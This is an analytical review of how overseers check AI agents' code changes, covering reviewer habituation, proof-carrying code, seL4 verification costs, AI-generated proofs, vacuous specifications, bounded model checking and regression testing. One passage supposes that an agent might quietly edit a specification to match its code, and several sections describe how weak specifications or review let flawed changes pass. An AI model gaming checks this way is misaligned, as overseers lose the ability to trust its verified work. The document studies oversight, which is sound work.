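A change can have a recorded review and still get little scrutiny. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents between January and July 2025. From the earlier half of each person's reviews to the later half, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Many reviews only leave comments. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

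Reviewers also left fewer comments on particular lines, with the average falling from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their experience to 0.79 in the last. Over the same span, the median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think the changes spent longer in the queue and that reviewers then inspected them less actively. They call this habituation, meaning that people stop looking closely after many uneventful approvals.

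The obvious alternative is that the agents got better. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the period. They did offer several arguments against this explanation:

- Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. Yu and colleagues reason that someone who had merely learned to trust good code would approve more often but inspect just as closely. But comments measure faults found as well as effort, and better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments.
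- Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period. This makes a general drop in standards unlikely, but an improvement in the agents would produce the same contrast.
- Approval followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date. This is the best of the arguments, since better agents should affect new and experienced reviewers alike. However, a person's experience and the date always increase together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer instructions and more suitable tasks.

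So the data fit habituation but do not establish it. The rise in approvals is also modest. Even in the last tenth of their experience, reviewers approved in only 42% of reviews.

This result is compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that oversight of agents' changes is increasing, although they present the two as opposed. Yu and colleagues looked only at changes that somebody reviewed, so they could not detect a fall in the number that nobody reviewed. Agarwal and colleagues mostly counted whether a human took part, which is weak evidence of how carefully that person read. Their data also continue for seven months after the other study ends. Projects may have started to review more of the agents' changes while individual reviewers gave each one less attention.

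### Failing, or working slowly under load

If review were failing, reviewers would likely approve changes quickly with few comments, more changes would be merged unread, and more defects would reach users. If review were working under a heavy load, waits would likely be long, reviewers would leave plenty of comments and requests for revision, and the number of defects would stay fairly steady.

The firms that Chen and Stratton studied look much more like the second case. Open-source projects are harder to judge. In mid-2025 many of them merged agents' changes without review, and the median time from opening a pull request to merging it was about 20 minutes for agent-written changes. By early 2026 that median had risen to two or three hours, still well below the roughly eight hours for human changes. A shorter wait could mean a shallower review, or that the person who ran the agent was there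 to approve its work.

Some vendor figures seem to support the gloomier view. NetForemost cites a 2026 report on 22,000 developers by Faros, which sells engineering analytics. Where teams used AI heavily, median review time rose by 441%, and 31% more pull requests were merged without human review. The longer review time fits either view. The 31% could mean that standards fell, but if it is a count and not a share, it might only reflect growth in the total number of pull requests. In the firms Chen and Stratton studied, the total rose by 35.7%, so teams that skipped review at the same rate as before would have had 35.7% more unreviewed pull requests.

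Human review at well-organized firms was probably still working in mid-2026, though with longer delays. The case that it works is weaker for open-source projects, where more changes now get a review but often only from the person who ran the agent. None of these studies measured the share of defects that reviewers catch, which would settle the question. A reviewer who catches half of all defects can leave a very similar record of approvals, comments and waiting times to one who catches nearly all of them.

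Firms also can't keep moving people from coding to review indefinitely. According to Woodruff, 82.8% of reviews in Chen and Stratton's data came from someone who already knew the code. New employees can't review code well until they have learned the system, and Catalini and colleagues' argument about lost practice suggests that learning it may become harder as people do less coding. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, humans still did most of the reviewing.

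Chen and Stratton also simulated what might happen by 2031. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. These model results are untested, but a gap that large gives managers a strong reason to demand faster reviews. Woodruff worries about how managers will get them. A team can make changes smaller and improve its tests, so that people understand each change sooner, or it can tell reviewers to approve more readily. Both reduce time to approval, and the difference may not show up until a defect reaches users months later.

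## Proof-carrying code: making the proposer supply the proof

An overseer whose reviewers are fully occupied can publish a rule and accept only changes that come with a proof that they satisfy it. The proposer then has to produce the proof, and the overseer just runs a program to check it.

Necula and Lee (1996) developed a scheme of this kind in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* and named it proof-carrying code. Their overseer was an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and devices. Some applications run faster if they can install small pieces of their own code in the kernel, but faulty or malicious code there can crash the machine or read other users' data.

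### From policy to proof

The scheme has four steps:

1. The host (here the kernel) publishes a safety policy. It consists of a precondition, which states what the host guarantees when it calls the code, a set of logical rules that proofs may use, and a *verification-condition generator*, a procedure that turns a program into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program can never break the policy.
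2. The producer writes the program, runs the generator on it and proves the resulting formula.
3. The producer sends the machine code and the proof together.
4. The host runs the generator on the code it received and checks that the attached proof really proves that formula. If it does, the code runs with no further checks. If not, the host refuses it.

The host computes the formula itself, so a producer can't use a proof about a different program. If someone alters the code in transit, the formula normally changes and the proof no longer matches it. If the altered code still passes the check, it is still safe. A digital signature gives weaker assurance because it shows only who sent the code, and a trusted sender can sign an unsafe program.

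A small example shows how the formula arises. Suppose the host gives the program an array *a* with *n* entries, numbered 0 to *n* − 1, and a whole number *i*. Write safe(*j*) for "the policy permits reading entry *j*". The precondition says that *i* ≥ 0, and that safe(*j*) holds for every *j* with 0 ≤ *j* < *n*. The program has three lines:

1. If *i* ≥ *n*, go to line 3.
2. Read *a*[*i*].
3. Stop.

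The generator works backward from the end. Stopping requires nothing. Line 2 requires safe(*i*). Line 1 skips line 2 when *i* ≥ *n*, so the requirement matters only when *i* < *n*. The whole formula is therefore

precondition ⇒ (*i* < *n* ⇒ safe(*i*)).

To prove it, assume the precondition and *i* < *n*. The precondition gives *i* ≥ 0, so *i* lies between 0 and *n* − 1, and safe(*i*) follows.

Suppose the programmer wrote *i* > *n* in line 1, a common mistake. For the formula to be true, safe(*i*) must then hold even when *i* = *n*. The precondition does not cover entry *n*, so no proof exists, and the host refuses the program without having to find the bug or know what the program was for.

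The host will also refuse a safe program if the producer can't find a proof, which is a false rejection. The producer can often avoid this by adding a run-time check like the one in line 1, though the check slows the program somewhat.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters, small programs that check whether each incoming network packet should go to an application. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language. The policy let a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forward, which ruled out endless loops.

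| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| Packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| Packets to one port (TCP) | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. The simple prover took 5 to 10 seconds to produce a proof when it could finish without help, which was thousands of times as long as it took to check one.

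The filters also ran fast, because the kernel no longer had to monitor them. The BSD Packet Filter, the standard alternative, was about ten times slower because it interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran. The filters with proofs were also about 25% faster than filters with checks inserted into their machine code. For the fourth filter, the faster running time made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets when compared with the BSD Packet Filter, and after 28,000 when compared with inserted checks. Necula and Lee counted roughly 1,000 packets a second on their network, so this would take about one second in the first case and half a minute in the second.

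This is close to ideal for a verification budget, because one policy served every filter, the producer supplied the evidence, and checking it took a couple of milliseconds. But the programs were tiny, the policy covered only memory safety and termination, and none of the four filters contained a loop. Necula and Lee did certify a 39-instruction checksum routine with a loop, and the host checked its proof in 3.6 milliseconds. However, they had to write by hand the *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true each time the program goes around the loop. They considered finding such invariants the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically.

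### What the host still has to trust

The proof checker took about five pages of C, short enough that a suspicious programmer could write a new one. However, the host also relies on the generator, the logical rules and the description of the processor built into them. If the generator models an instruction incorrectly, unsafe code can come with a valid proof.

Andrew Appel proposed *foundational* proof-carrying code in 2001 to shrink this trusted part. The producer has to prove safety directly from the axioms of logic and a definition of what each machine instruction does. Producers may still use a generator, but they must also prove that its formulas imply safety, so a mistake in the generator leaves them without a valid proof. Appel and colleagues later reduced everything the host must trust, including the checker, the axioms and the definition of safety, to under 2,700 lines. Foundational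 proofs are harder to construct, and that work again falls on the producer.

eBPF, Linux's modern descendant of the packet filter, requires no proof. Instead, the kernel analyzes each submitted program itself. When the host does the analysis, every improvement in what it can accept adds code that it has to trust. The eBPF analyzer grew from 7,306 lines in March 2019 to 17,904 in April 2023, and developers have largely dismissed the idea of letting ordinary users submit programs to it as unsafe.

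Lean, a programming language and tool for writing and checking proofs, has a small trusted checker, for the same reason that Necula and Lee kept theirs small. Slides from Lean (2026) list independent versions of the checker written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. An overseer can run several of them on the same proof, so that a false proof passes only if it exploits a flaw in every one.

### Certificates that are too large

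A simple checker still has to read the whole proof. Necula and Lee warned that proofs can grow exponentially with the size of the program, especially in long runs of if-statements. They had not run into this problem themselves, and suggested this was because they wrote their programs by hand and people find programs with such long runs hard to understand. That explanation may not apply to code that AI systems write. Adding invariants between parts of a program helps, because it splits one large proof into several small ones.

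A problem in mathematics shows how large a proof can get. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether one can sort the whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*². This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, and a certificate need only list each number's group, which takes less than a kilobyte. It becomes impossible once 7,825 is included, and their computer-checked proof of this took up almost 200 terabytes. They also published a 68-gigabyte version from which anyone can rebuild the full proof.

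Safety proofs resemble the second case, since they show that no input leads to harm. Most are much smaller than that, because programmers usually have a reason why their code is safe and the proof can follow it. At one stage, a computer took about eight hours to check the complete proofs of seL4, the best-known verified kernel. An overseer can also refuse any proof over a set size, and the producer then has to simplify the program or find a shorter proof.

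### What the proofs of seL4 cost

The verification burden is the resources needed for proof divided by those needed to write the program and do basic testing. An organization can measure these resources in person-years, money or *tokens*, the small units of text by which AI companies charge for their models.

seL4 is a small operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers proved that the C code does what an abstract specification says on every input, a much stronger property than memory safety. People often put its verification burden at 5, from about 20 person-years of proof and 4 of implementation. The 4 is a software tool's estimate of what such a kernel would normally cost. According to Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, the team spent only 2.2 person-years on development and 20.5 on the correctness proof, which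 gives a burden of about 9.

However, 9 of the 20.5 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse. Counting only the roughly 11 specific to seL4 brings the burden back to 5. Klein and colleagues expected that a similar new kernel would need about 6 person-years of proof and 2 of development, a burden of 3. The same project therefore supports any figure from 3 to 9, depending on how one counts the initial effort.

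The whole project cost $362 per line of code. Klein and colleagues compare this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a high level of security certification with weaker requirements. (Their 2009 paper printed $10,000 by mistake.) The proof also exposed 144 defects in the C code, beyond the 16 already found through student projects and work on a version for another processor.

### What it costs to change a proved program

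An overseer mostly judges changes to existing systems, so the cost of repairing a proof matters at least as much as the cost of the first one. Klein and colleagues give several examples:

| Change to seL4 | Extent of the change | Work to prove it correct again |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimization | About a day's programming | 2–3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones | A day's programming | Under a quarter of a person-month |
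| Faster route for messages between programs | A substantial optimization | About 5 person-months |
| New scheduling method | Small edits to almost every use of the scheduler | 9 person-months |
| Single-use permissions for replies | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months' programming | 1.5–2 person-years |

The reply permissions show why lines of code are a poor guide to proof effort. seL4 creates these permissions while handling a message and deletes them after one use. This behavior broke several invariants about permissions in general, and the team had to prove replacement invariants for the whole kernel. Klein and colleagues (2009) wrote that the amount of "conceptual cross-cutting was huge".

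The proof requirement affected which changes got into the kernel. Developers tested changes in a separate version of the code and moved them into the main version only after talking to the verification team. In 2014, some improvements to the kernel's response times were still waiting for a proof. The fastest unverified version passed a message in 188 processor cycles, while the verified version took 227. Requiring a proof left users of the verified kernel with somewhat slower software, but it also spared them a common kind of update, fixes for implementation bugs.

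In *Adapting to demand*, the seL4 proof team reports that it now mainly adapts a large body of old proofs to a changing system, rather than writing new proofs about a stable one. Each processor architecture also needs its own proofs. The seL4 Foundation has since reported that the company Proofcraft completed the proof of confidentiality for 64-bit Arm processors, after earlier proofs of correctness and integrity.

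### How far AI has lowered the cost

In early 2025, AI models could rarely prove code correct in Lean. On VERINA, a set of programming tasks published that year, the best model completed fewer than 5% of the proofs when given one attempt at each. On CLEVER, another Lean benchmark, models fully solved almost none of the 161 problems.

Results depended heavily on the language. *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. The models succeeded on 82.2% of tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model had to write more of it. The paper also suggests that models had been trained on Lean mainly for mathematics. By June 2026, the agent in *AxDafny* (Breen and colleagues, 2026) could complete the proofs of 92.7% of the 782 programs in DafnyBench,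 while dafny-annotator, a 2024 method, had managed about half.

Researchers have also tested models on seL4 itself, where GPT-4 proved 27% of a sample of theorems. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model small enough to run on an organization's own computers, and it proved 52% of 660 theorems. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) proved 77.6% of the theorems it was tested on. These results come from different selections of theorems, so they show a trend but not an exact rate of progress.

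They also overstate how much of the original labor AI could now replace. Zhang and colleagues gave their model the definitions and previously proved lemmas relevant to each theorem, so much of the difficult work was already done. In the seL4 project, finding and proving the right invariants took 80% of the effort in the larger of the two proof stages.

*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers to report what its proofs cost. Its agent edits a proof as a tree of steps, with the remaining goals shown at each branch, so the model does not have to keep searching through a text file. Using GPT-5.5, the agent proved 97.7% of a set of goals from C programs at an average of $1.50 per successful proof, and 89.2% of a harder set at $3.90. On 50 of the harder goals, it proved 92% at $4.20 each, while Amazon's agent with the same model proved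 38% at $12.70 each, so the design of the tool evidently matters a great deal.

Xu and colleagues also estimate what verifying seL4 would cost. The verification involves about 70,000 proof goals, or 140,000 counting every version in the project's history. It would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million at $12.60 per goal, the average for another published agent, and between $105,000 and $210,000 at $1.50 per goal. The human project cost about $3.1 million including development, based on Klein and colleagues' price per line. The estimate at $1.50 is optimistic because it leaves out the cost of failed attempts, seL4's goals may be harder, and someone still has to work out which invariants to prove.

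Cheaper proofs do not necessarily lower the verification burden, because AI also makes code cheaper. The C compiler that de Moura mentions cost under 20 cents a line. Even the lowest estimate for seL4's proofs is about $12 a line, or 60 times as much. The two programs are very different, so this is not a measured burden, but it suggests that the ratio could be well above seL4's original 5 even after a large fall in the cost of proof. A higher ratio will affect the budget of an organization that pays for both the code and the proof. An overseer who receives proofs from outside proposers will mostly notice that fewer changes arrive.

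### Valid proofs of weak specifications

All these success rates count proofs that a checker accepted. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined what such proofs establish. They rebuilt an earlier system that has a model write programs in Dafny and then translates them into Python, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on a standard set of small programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the part that specifies what the result should be. Dafny had proved things about those programs, such as that they finish, but not that they give the right answer.

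Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to the separate specification. That figure may undercount the programs that state a good requirement, since a program can do so without referring to another file. The 94.7% figure does not have this problem.

A program's postcondition can also be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification only requires the result to be zero or more. A program that always returns 0 satisfies that specification. In their own system, which requires at least one postcondition in each component to refer to the specification, between 11% and 15% of verified programs still failed hidden tests. They caution that errors elsewhere, such as in the translation to another language, could explain some of these failures.

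Specifications also commonly omit speed. Breen and colleagues' agent produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competition problems. When they translated the solutions into Python and ran the competition's own tests, only 6 passed, while 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. None failed because of a wrong answer, so the proofs were good evidence for what they covered.

Even an impressive theorem can guarantee less than it seems to. An AI agent rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, at every compression level. A compressor and decompressor that left the file unchanged would satisfy the same theorem, but the real program also passed zlib's test suite, which rules that out. A later search for bugs turned up two problems that the proof didn't cover. A crafted archive could make the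 program run out of memory, because nobody had verified the part that reads archives, and there was a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof assumed was correct.

### Whether proof becomes ordinary

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI will make formal verification a normal part of software engineering. Until now, for most systems, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. seL4 needed 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of code, and Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people could write such proofs. AI models suit this work because the checker rejects a bad proof and the model can try again. People could then stop reading AI-written code, much as they don't read the machine code compilers produce.

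Kleppmann accepts that the hard part would become knowing whether the specification matches what people want, but expects this to be much less work than writing proofs. seL4 provides some evidence for this, since its abstract specification took about four person-months to write, roughly a sixtieth of the effort the proof took.

Those four months do not include finding the mistakes in the specification. The first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the more detailed design below it. About half of these related to bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. An AI agent that finds a mismatch between the specification and the code might report it, or might quietly change the specification to match the code. An overseer who relies on such proofs should not let the agent edit the specification without approval, and each approval takes some of the human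 time that the proof was supposed to save.

Reading a specification instead of the code may save reviewers less time than they hope. Klein and colleagues (2009) estimated that seL4's specification would be about a third as long as its C code if both were in the same notation. Reviewers who can read 4,000 lines a day could then cover 12,000 lines of such code, if they read formal logic as fast as ordinary code. The saving is far larger for some programs, such as a sorting routine, which a few lines can specify however elaborate its code is. But much commercial software consists of many rules for particular cases, and its specification may be nearly as long as the program.

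AI can write specifications too. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that studied three existing codebases, decided what to prove and produced more than 1,200 checked theorems with almost no human work. The agents found real bugs in a drone's autopilot, so the method is useful even if nobody reads the theorems. But someone has to know which behavior the theorems cover before using them to certify a change, and the number of theorems doesn't show that.

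Software can do part of this work. Vempaty and colleagues' check for postconditions that ignore the specification takes under ten milliseconds. They also describe a check that runs the specification on correct and deliberately wrong sample outputs, and flags the specification if it accepts a wrong one. This would catch the faulty specification for the largest number in a list, but it won't catch a missing requirement that nobody thought to test in the samples.

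Kleppmann is probably right that proofs will become much more common, since they have become much easier to produce and the prover can be unreliable as long as the checker rejects invalid proofs. They will save the most human attention where many changes share one specification, such as "never read outside this memory". When a new feature needs its own specification, the overseer has to read that specification, accept a weaker guarantee or use a partial method such as a bounded check.

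Some changes have no proof in sight, however much effort the proposer spends. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a developer of the testing library Hypothesis, points out that even a small language model contains billions of numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. It also stresses the gaps between the property people care about, the specification, the running program and the physical world. A proof that a new model version will behave well would have to bridge all of these gaps. This is why the Gödel machine, an imagined program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement, remains theoretical. An overseer can still demand proofs for the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that limits which files it can open.

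## Cheaper partial checks: bounded model checking and re-checking only what changed

A full proof has to cover every run of a program, however long, and much of the work is finding the invariants that make this possible. An overseer without the resources for a full proof can instead check every run up to a fixed length and ignore longer ones, or start from a version that has already passed its checks and examine only what a change could have affected.

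### Checking every run up to a limit

A model checker is a program that searches the states a system can reach for one that violates the specification. A state is the values of all the system's variables at one moment, and the number of states can be enormous. *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) therefore introduced *bounded model checking*, which considers only runs of at most *k* steps. It turns the question "can an error occur within *k* steps?" into a formula whose variables are each true or false, and passes the formula to a SAT solver, which either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist.

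If *P* is a property that should hold in every state, the formula is

*I*(*s*₀) ∧ *T*(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ (¬*P*(*s*₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬*P*(*s*ₖ)),

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

- *s*₀ to *s*ₖ are the states of the run, from the start to step *k*.
- *I*(*s*₀) requires the run to begin in a permitted starting state.
- Each *T* requires that the program can get from one state to the next in a single step. Together, the *T*s rule out sequences that the program could never produce.
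- The last bracket requires at least one of the states to violate *P*.

Any values that make the whole formula true describe a run that leads to an error, and a developer can follow that run step by step. If no such values exist, no run of up to *k* steps leads to an error.

Suppose a program stores incoming messages in a buffer with 11 slots. In each step, either one more message arrives or the program sends everything in the buffer and empties it. The program doesn't check whether the buffer is full. Let *n* be the number of stored messages. Then *I* is *n* = 0, *T* is "the next *n* is either *n* + 1 or 0", and *P* is *n* ≤ 11.

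With *k* = 10, *n* can't get past 10, so the solver proves that no run of up to ten steps fails, and the change passes despite the bug. With *k* = 12, the solver is sure to find the run in which twelve messages arrive in a row. It is the only one of the 4,096 twelve-step runs that fails, so a handful of random tests would almost certainly miss it.

### How deep is deep enough

The *completeness threshold* is a number of steps within which a program can reach an error if it can reach one at all. As *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) explains, a bounded check that goes beyond this threshold is as good as an unbounded proof.

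According to *Bounded Model Checking of Max-Plus Linear Systems via Predicate Abstractions* (2019), the system's *diameter* can serve as the threshold for a property that must hold in every state. The diameter is the most steps needed to get from any state to any other by the shortest route. If the message program keeps *n* in 8 bits, *n* has 256 possible values and the diameter is 255, which is easy to check. If it uses 32 bits, as many programs would, the diameter is over four billion. Checking twelve steps would be enough to expose the fault, but the overseer couldn't know that without already knowing about the fault. Real programs have many variables, and *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* notes that the obvious upper limit on the threshold grows exponentially with the number of bits in the state.

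The formula above grows in proportion to *k*, since each extra step adds one *T* and one *P*. For more complicated properties, Biere and colleagues' original translation grows with the square of *k*, so going from 10 steps to 100 can make that part of the formula a hundred times as long. Loops in software lengthen the formula further. In *CBMC*, an interview with Junges (2025), Daniel Kroening, co-creator of the model checker CBMC, explains that an addition inside a loop needs its own copy of a 32-bit adding circuit each time the loop repeats. With one loop inside another, ten repetitions of each require 100 copies, and 100 repetitions of each require 10,000. The solver's running time is harder to predict than the formula's length, and in the worst case it grows exponentially.

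One way to avoid going so deep is *k-induction*. The checker shows that no error occurs in the first *k* steps, and that any *k* consecutive error-free steps lead to another error-free step. Together these cover runs of every length. Suppose the programmer repairs the message program so that a message can arrive only when *n* is below 11. Then a state with *n* ≤ 11 always leads to another such state, and *k* = 1 is enough even with a 32-bit counter. In other programs, the second check can fail even though the program is correct, because the solver includes starting states that the program never reaches. Someone then has to supply an invariant that excludes them, which is the work the bounded check was meant to avoid.

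Finding out which sizes matter can also help. *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* (2023) describes a program that depends on two sizes, one of them the length of a list. Analysis shows that checking the other size only at 2 covers all its values. The overseer can use the time saved to check longer lists, for instance of up to 15 elements, but the guarantee still covers only lists up to the longest length checked.

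### Bounded proofs on every change at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has routinely used CBMC, which checks programs written in C, in software development. Chong, Cook and colleagues (2020), in *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow*, describe its use on AWS C Common, a library of basic data structures that other Amazon software relies on. For each function they wrote a harness, a program that averaged 20 lines. A harness looks like an ordinary test, but it states conditions that the input must meet instead of giving one particular input. CBMC then checks every input that meets those conditions.

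One engineer and two interns covered 171 functions in 24 weeks, or about two person-days per function if all three worked full time. They found 83 problems and rated two as high severity, 31 as medium and 50 as low. They also wrote the fixes, and the library's developers accepted all of them.

All the proofs run again whenever someone proposes a change. The median proof takes 88 seconds, and starting up the system takes another 359 seconds on average. Because the proofs run in parallel, developers wait about as long as the slowest one takes. The harnesses and their supporting code come to about 4,900 lines, not counting comments. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer could read them in about 12 hours, and after that a machine can check the same properties on every change. Tuttle reports in *Model Checking Memory Safety of Industrial Code* that Amazon developers later wrote more than 800 such proofs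 for more than 18 projects, and that the company's systems ran up to 6,000 proofs a day.

These proofs show that the functions use memory safely and avoid certain other errors, such as dividing by zero, but they generally don't show that a function does its job. Chong and colleagues had CBMC confirm that it had followed every loop to its end, so the proofs cover runs of every length on the permitted inputs. They sometimes had to limit the size of those inputs to make the checks finish, and the CBMC quick-start guide warns that the assurance then covers only inputs within the limit.

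A proof also depends on the conditions its harness assumes. If the harness assumes that a list is valid and some other program passes an invalid one, the proof doesn't apply. Chong and colleagues therefore wrote many of these conditions into the library itself, where ordinary tests check them too. This exposed faulty tests in another Amazon project. They left open how to keep the proofs up to date once the verification team moves on, which has taken the seL4 team a lot of work.

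### Proving that two versions behave the same

Most changes leave most of a program unchanged. *When Regression Verification Meets CEGAR* (2018) describes two ways to use this: proving that the new version is equivalent to a previously verified one, or reusing results from the earlier verification.

*Regression verification* usually means proving that two versions of a program are equivalent. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022) explains how to reduce this to an ordinary verification task. A tool builds a small program that gives both versions the same input and asserts that their outputs match, and a verifier checks that assertion. The old version serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one. If both versions call a function that the tool has already proved unchanged, it can assume that the function gives the same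 output for the same input, without looking inside it again.

Exact equivalence suits a change that is supposed to preserve all behavior, such as refactoring or the translation of Bun, but not a bug fix, which has to change some behavior. Fixes still need checking. Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, cite a finding that 14.8% to 24.4% of fixes released for major operating systems were wrong. They use a weaker requirement, under which the old and new versions must agree only where the old one behaved acceptably, and only on the part of the output that matters.

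In the paper's example, a function trims a box by a fixed margin. The old version trims the width but forgets the height, and the new version trims both. Only one other function uses the result, and it reads just the width. A check for full equivalence would reject the fix because the height differs, while a check of the width alone would accept it.

Their tool can reduce the computation needed for the check by replacing the old function with a *contract*, a short statement of what the function guarantees. Here the contract might state that the new width is the old width minus 2. An AI model writes the contract, and a verifier checks that the old function satisfies it, so an incorrect contract can't make a faulty change pass.

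Charalambous and colleagues tested this on 272 pairs of small C programs, with a five-minute limit on each query to the verifier. Without contracts, the tool reached a verdict on only 70 pairs. It never declared two different programs equivalent, but it gave 14 apparent false alarms. Some of these resulted from mistakes in the benchmark, which wrongly labels at least nine pairs as equivalent.

Contracts raised the number of verdicts to between 102 and 106, depending on the AI model. With Claude Opus 4.8, they added nine correct verdicts and 26 false alarms. With every model, all the extra correct verdicts were for pairs of programs that really differed, so the contracts helped the tool reject more faulty changes but not certify additional sound ones. Well over half of the pairs still had no verdict, so an overseer who relies on this method needs another check for most changes, at least if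 those changes resemble the program pairs in this benchmark.

The guarantee also covers only inputs on which both versions finish, so a change that makes the program run forever on some input can pass. If the old version had a fault in the part being compared, a new version proved equivalent has it too.

### Running only the affected tests

Tests take much less work than proofs, but running all of them on every change still takes a lot of time. *Regression test selection* runs only the tests that a change could affect and reuses the earlier results for the rest. This could save a lot of time. *Names Are All You Need* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2026) cites a study of 13,961 sets of changes in which only about 8% to 17% of tests were relevant to a typical change.

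The difficulty is knowing which tests to rerun. Wang and colleagues built NameRTS for Python programs, where it is often hard to tell before a program runs which function a line of code will call. The tool works from names instead. It lists the names a test uses, finds all the code defined under those names, lists the names that code uses, and repeats until it finds nothing new. If this search reaches changed code, the test has to run. Two unrelated functions with the same name both count, so the search tends to select too many tests. NameRTS reduces the excess by dropping some links that the test didn't use in earlier runs.

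They compared it with two other tools on 500 changes to ten Python projects. To find out which tests each change really affected, they recorded which tests ran the changed code.

| Tool | Test files skipped | Testing time saved | Changes for which it selected every affected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NameRTS | 69.9% | 45.6% | 99.6% |
| BabelRTS | 28.4% | 22.0% | 76.6% |
| EkstaP | 7.4% | 3.1% | 100% |

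NameRTS saved less time than you would expect from the number of files it skipped, partly because its analysis and monitoring took about 10% as long as running every test. EkstaP selects a test whenever any file it imports has changed. This is safe but saves little, since the average test file in these projects imports 83% of the source files, directly or indirectly.

A tool that runs only the tests affected by a change can miss some of them if it misidentifies what the change affects. On the plotting library matplotlib, BabelRTS skipped 97.6% of test files but selected all the affected tests for only 14% of changes, because it looked for the source code in the wrong folder. An overseer who looked only at the time saved would have thought it the best tool for that project.

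NameRTS missed affected tests for two of the 500 changes. In one case, an earlier test had left data in a shared cache, so a later test skipped a function it would otherwise have run. NameRTS therefore wrongly treated the later test as not depending on that function. In the other, an outside library called a function in the project, and NameRTS doesn't analyze outside libraries. An affected test may still pass, so missing these tests didn't necessarily mean missing a bug.

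Some companies accept a small, known risk instead. According to *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), Facebook used machine learning to choose which tests to run, with at least a 99% chance of including one that would have detected a regression. Suppose developers propose ten defective changes a day, and the full set of tests would catch them all. Selection at this standard would miss at most about one defective change every ten days.

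A team can also set a time limit and choose the most useful tests that fit within it. With 60% of the full testing time, the best method in *Practical Pipeline-Aware Regression Test Optimization for Continuous Integration* (2025) selected 80.6% of the tests whose results had changed, compared with 59.0% for random selection. With half the full time, later runs revealed every changed result within ten cycles. These tests ran after the code was merged into the main version, though, so a fault could affect other developers' work before anyone noticed it.

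### Re-verifying a neural network after an update

Changing one function leaves the rest of a program's code unchanged, but updating a neural network usually changes weights throughout it. The old and new networks still often behave alike, and a verifier can use that similarity when checking the new one.

A typical property is that no slight change to the pixels of a given image makes the network classify it differently. Many networks use neurons that pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. The verifier first calculates a rough range for the network's output over all the slightly changed images. If this range is too wide to settle whether the property holds, the verifier picks a neuron and treats "input positive" and "input negative" as separate cases, which gives a narrower range for each. It keeps splitting until it has settled every case or found a violation. At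 worst, the number of cases doubles with every neuron.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that saves the tree of splits from verifying the old network. For the new network, IVAN goes straight to the final cases in that tree and recalculates their ranges with the new weights, which set how strongly neurons affect each other. It also leaves out splits that helped little the first time. In one small example, verifying the new network takes nine range calculations from scratch and three with IVAN.

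Most of the tests used networks whose weights had been rounded to 16 or 8 bits, a common way to make a network smaller and faster. IVAN's geometric mean speedup over starting from scratch was 2.4 times on image classifiers and 3.8 times on aircraft collision-avoidance networks. In the best case, it cut a check from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 seconds.

Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight at random to see when reuse stops helping. The table shows IVAN's speedup over starting fresh, so a figure below 1 means IVAN was slower.

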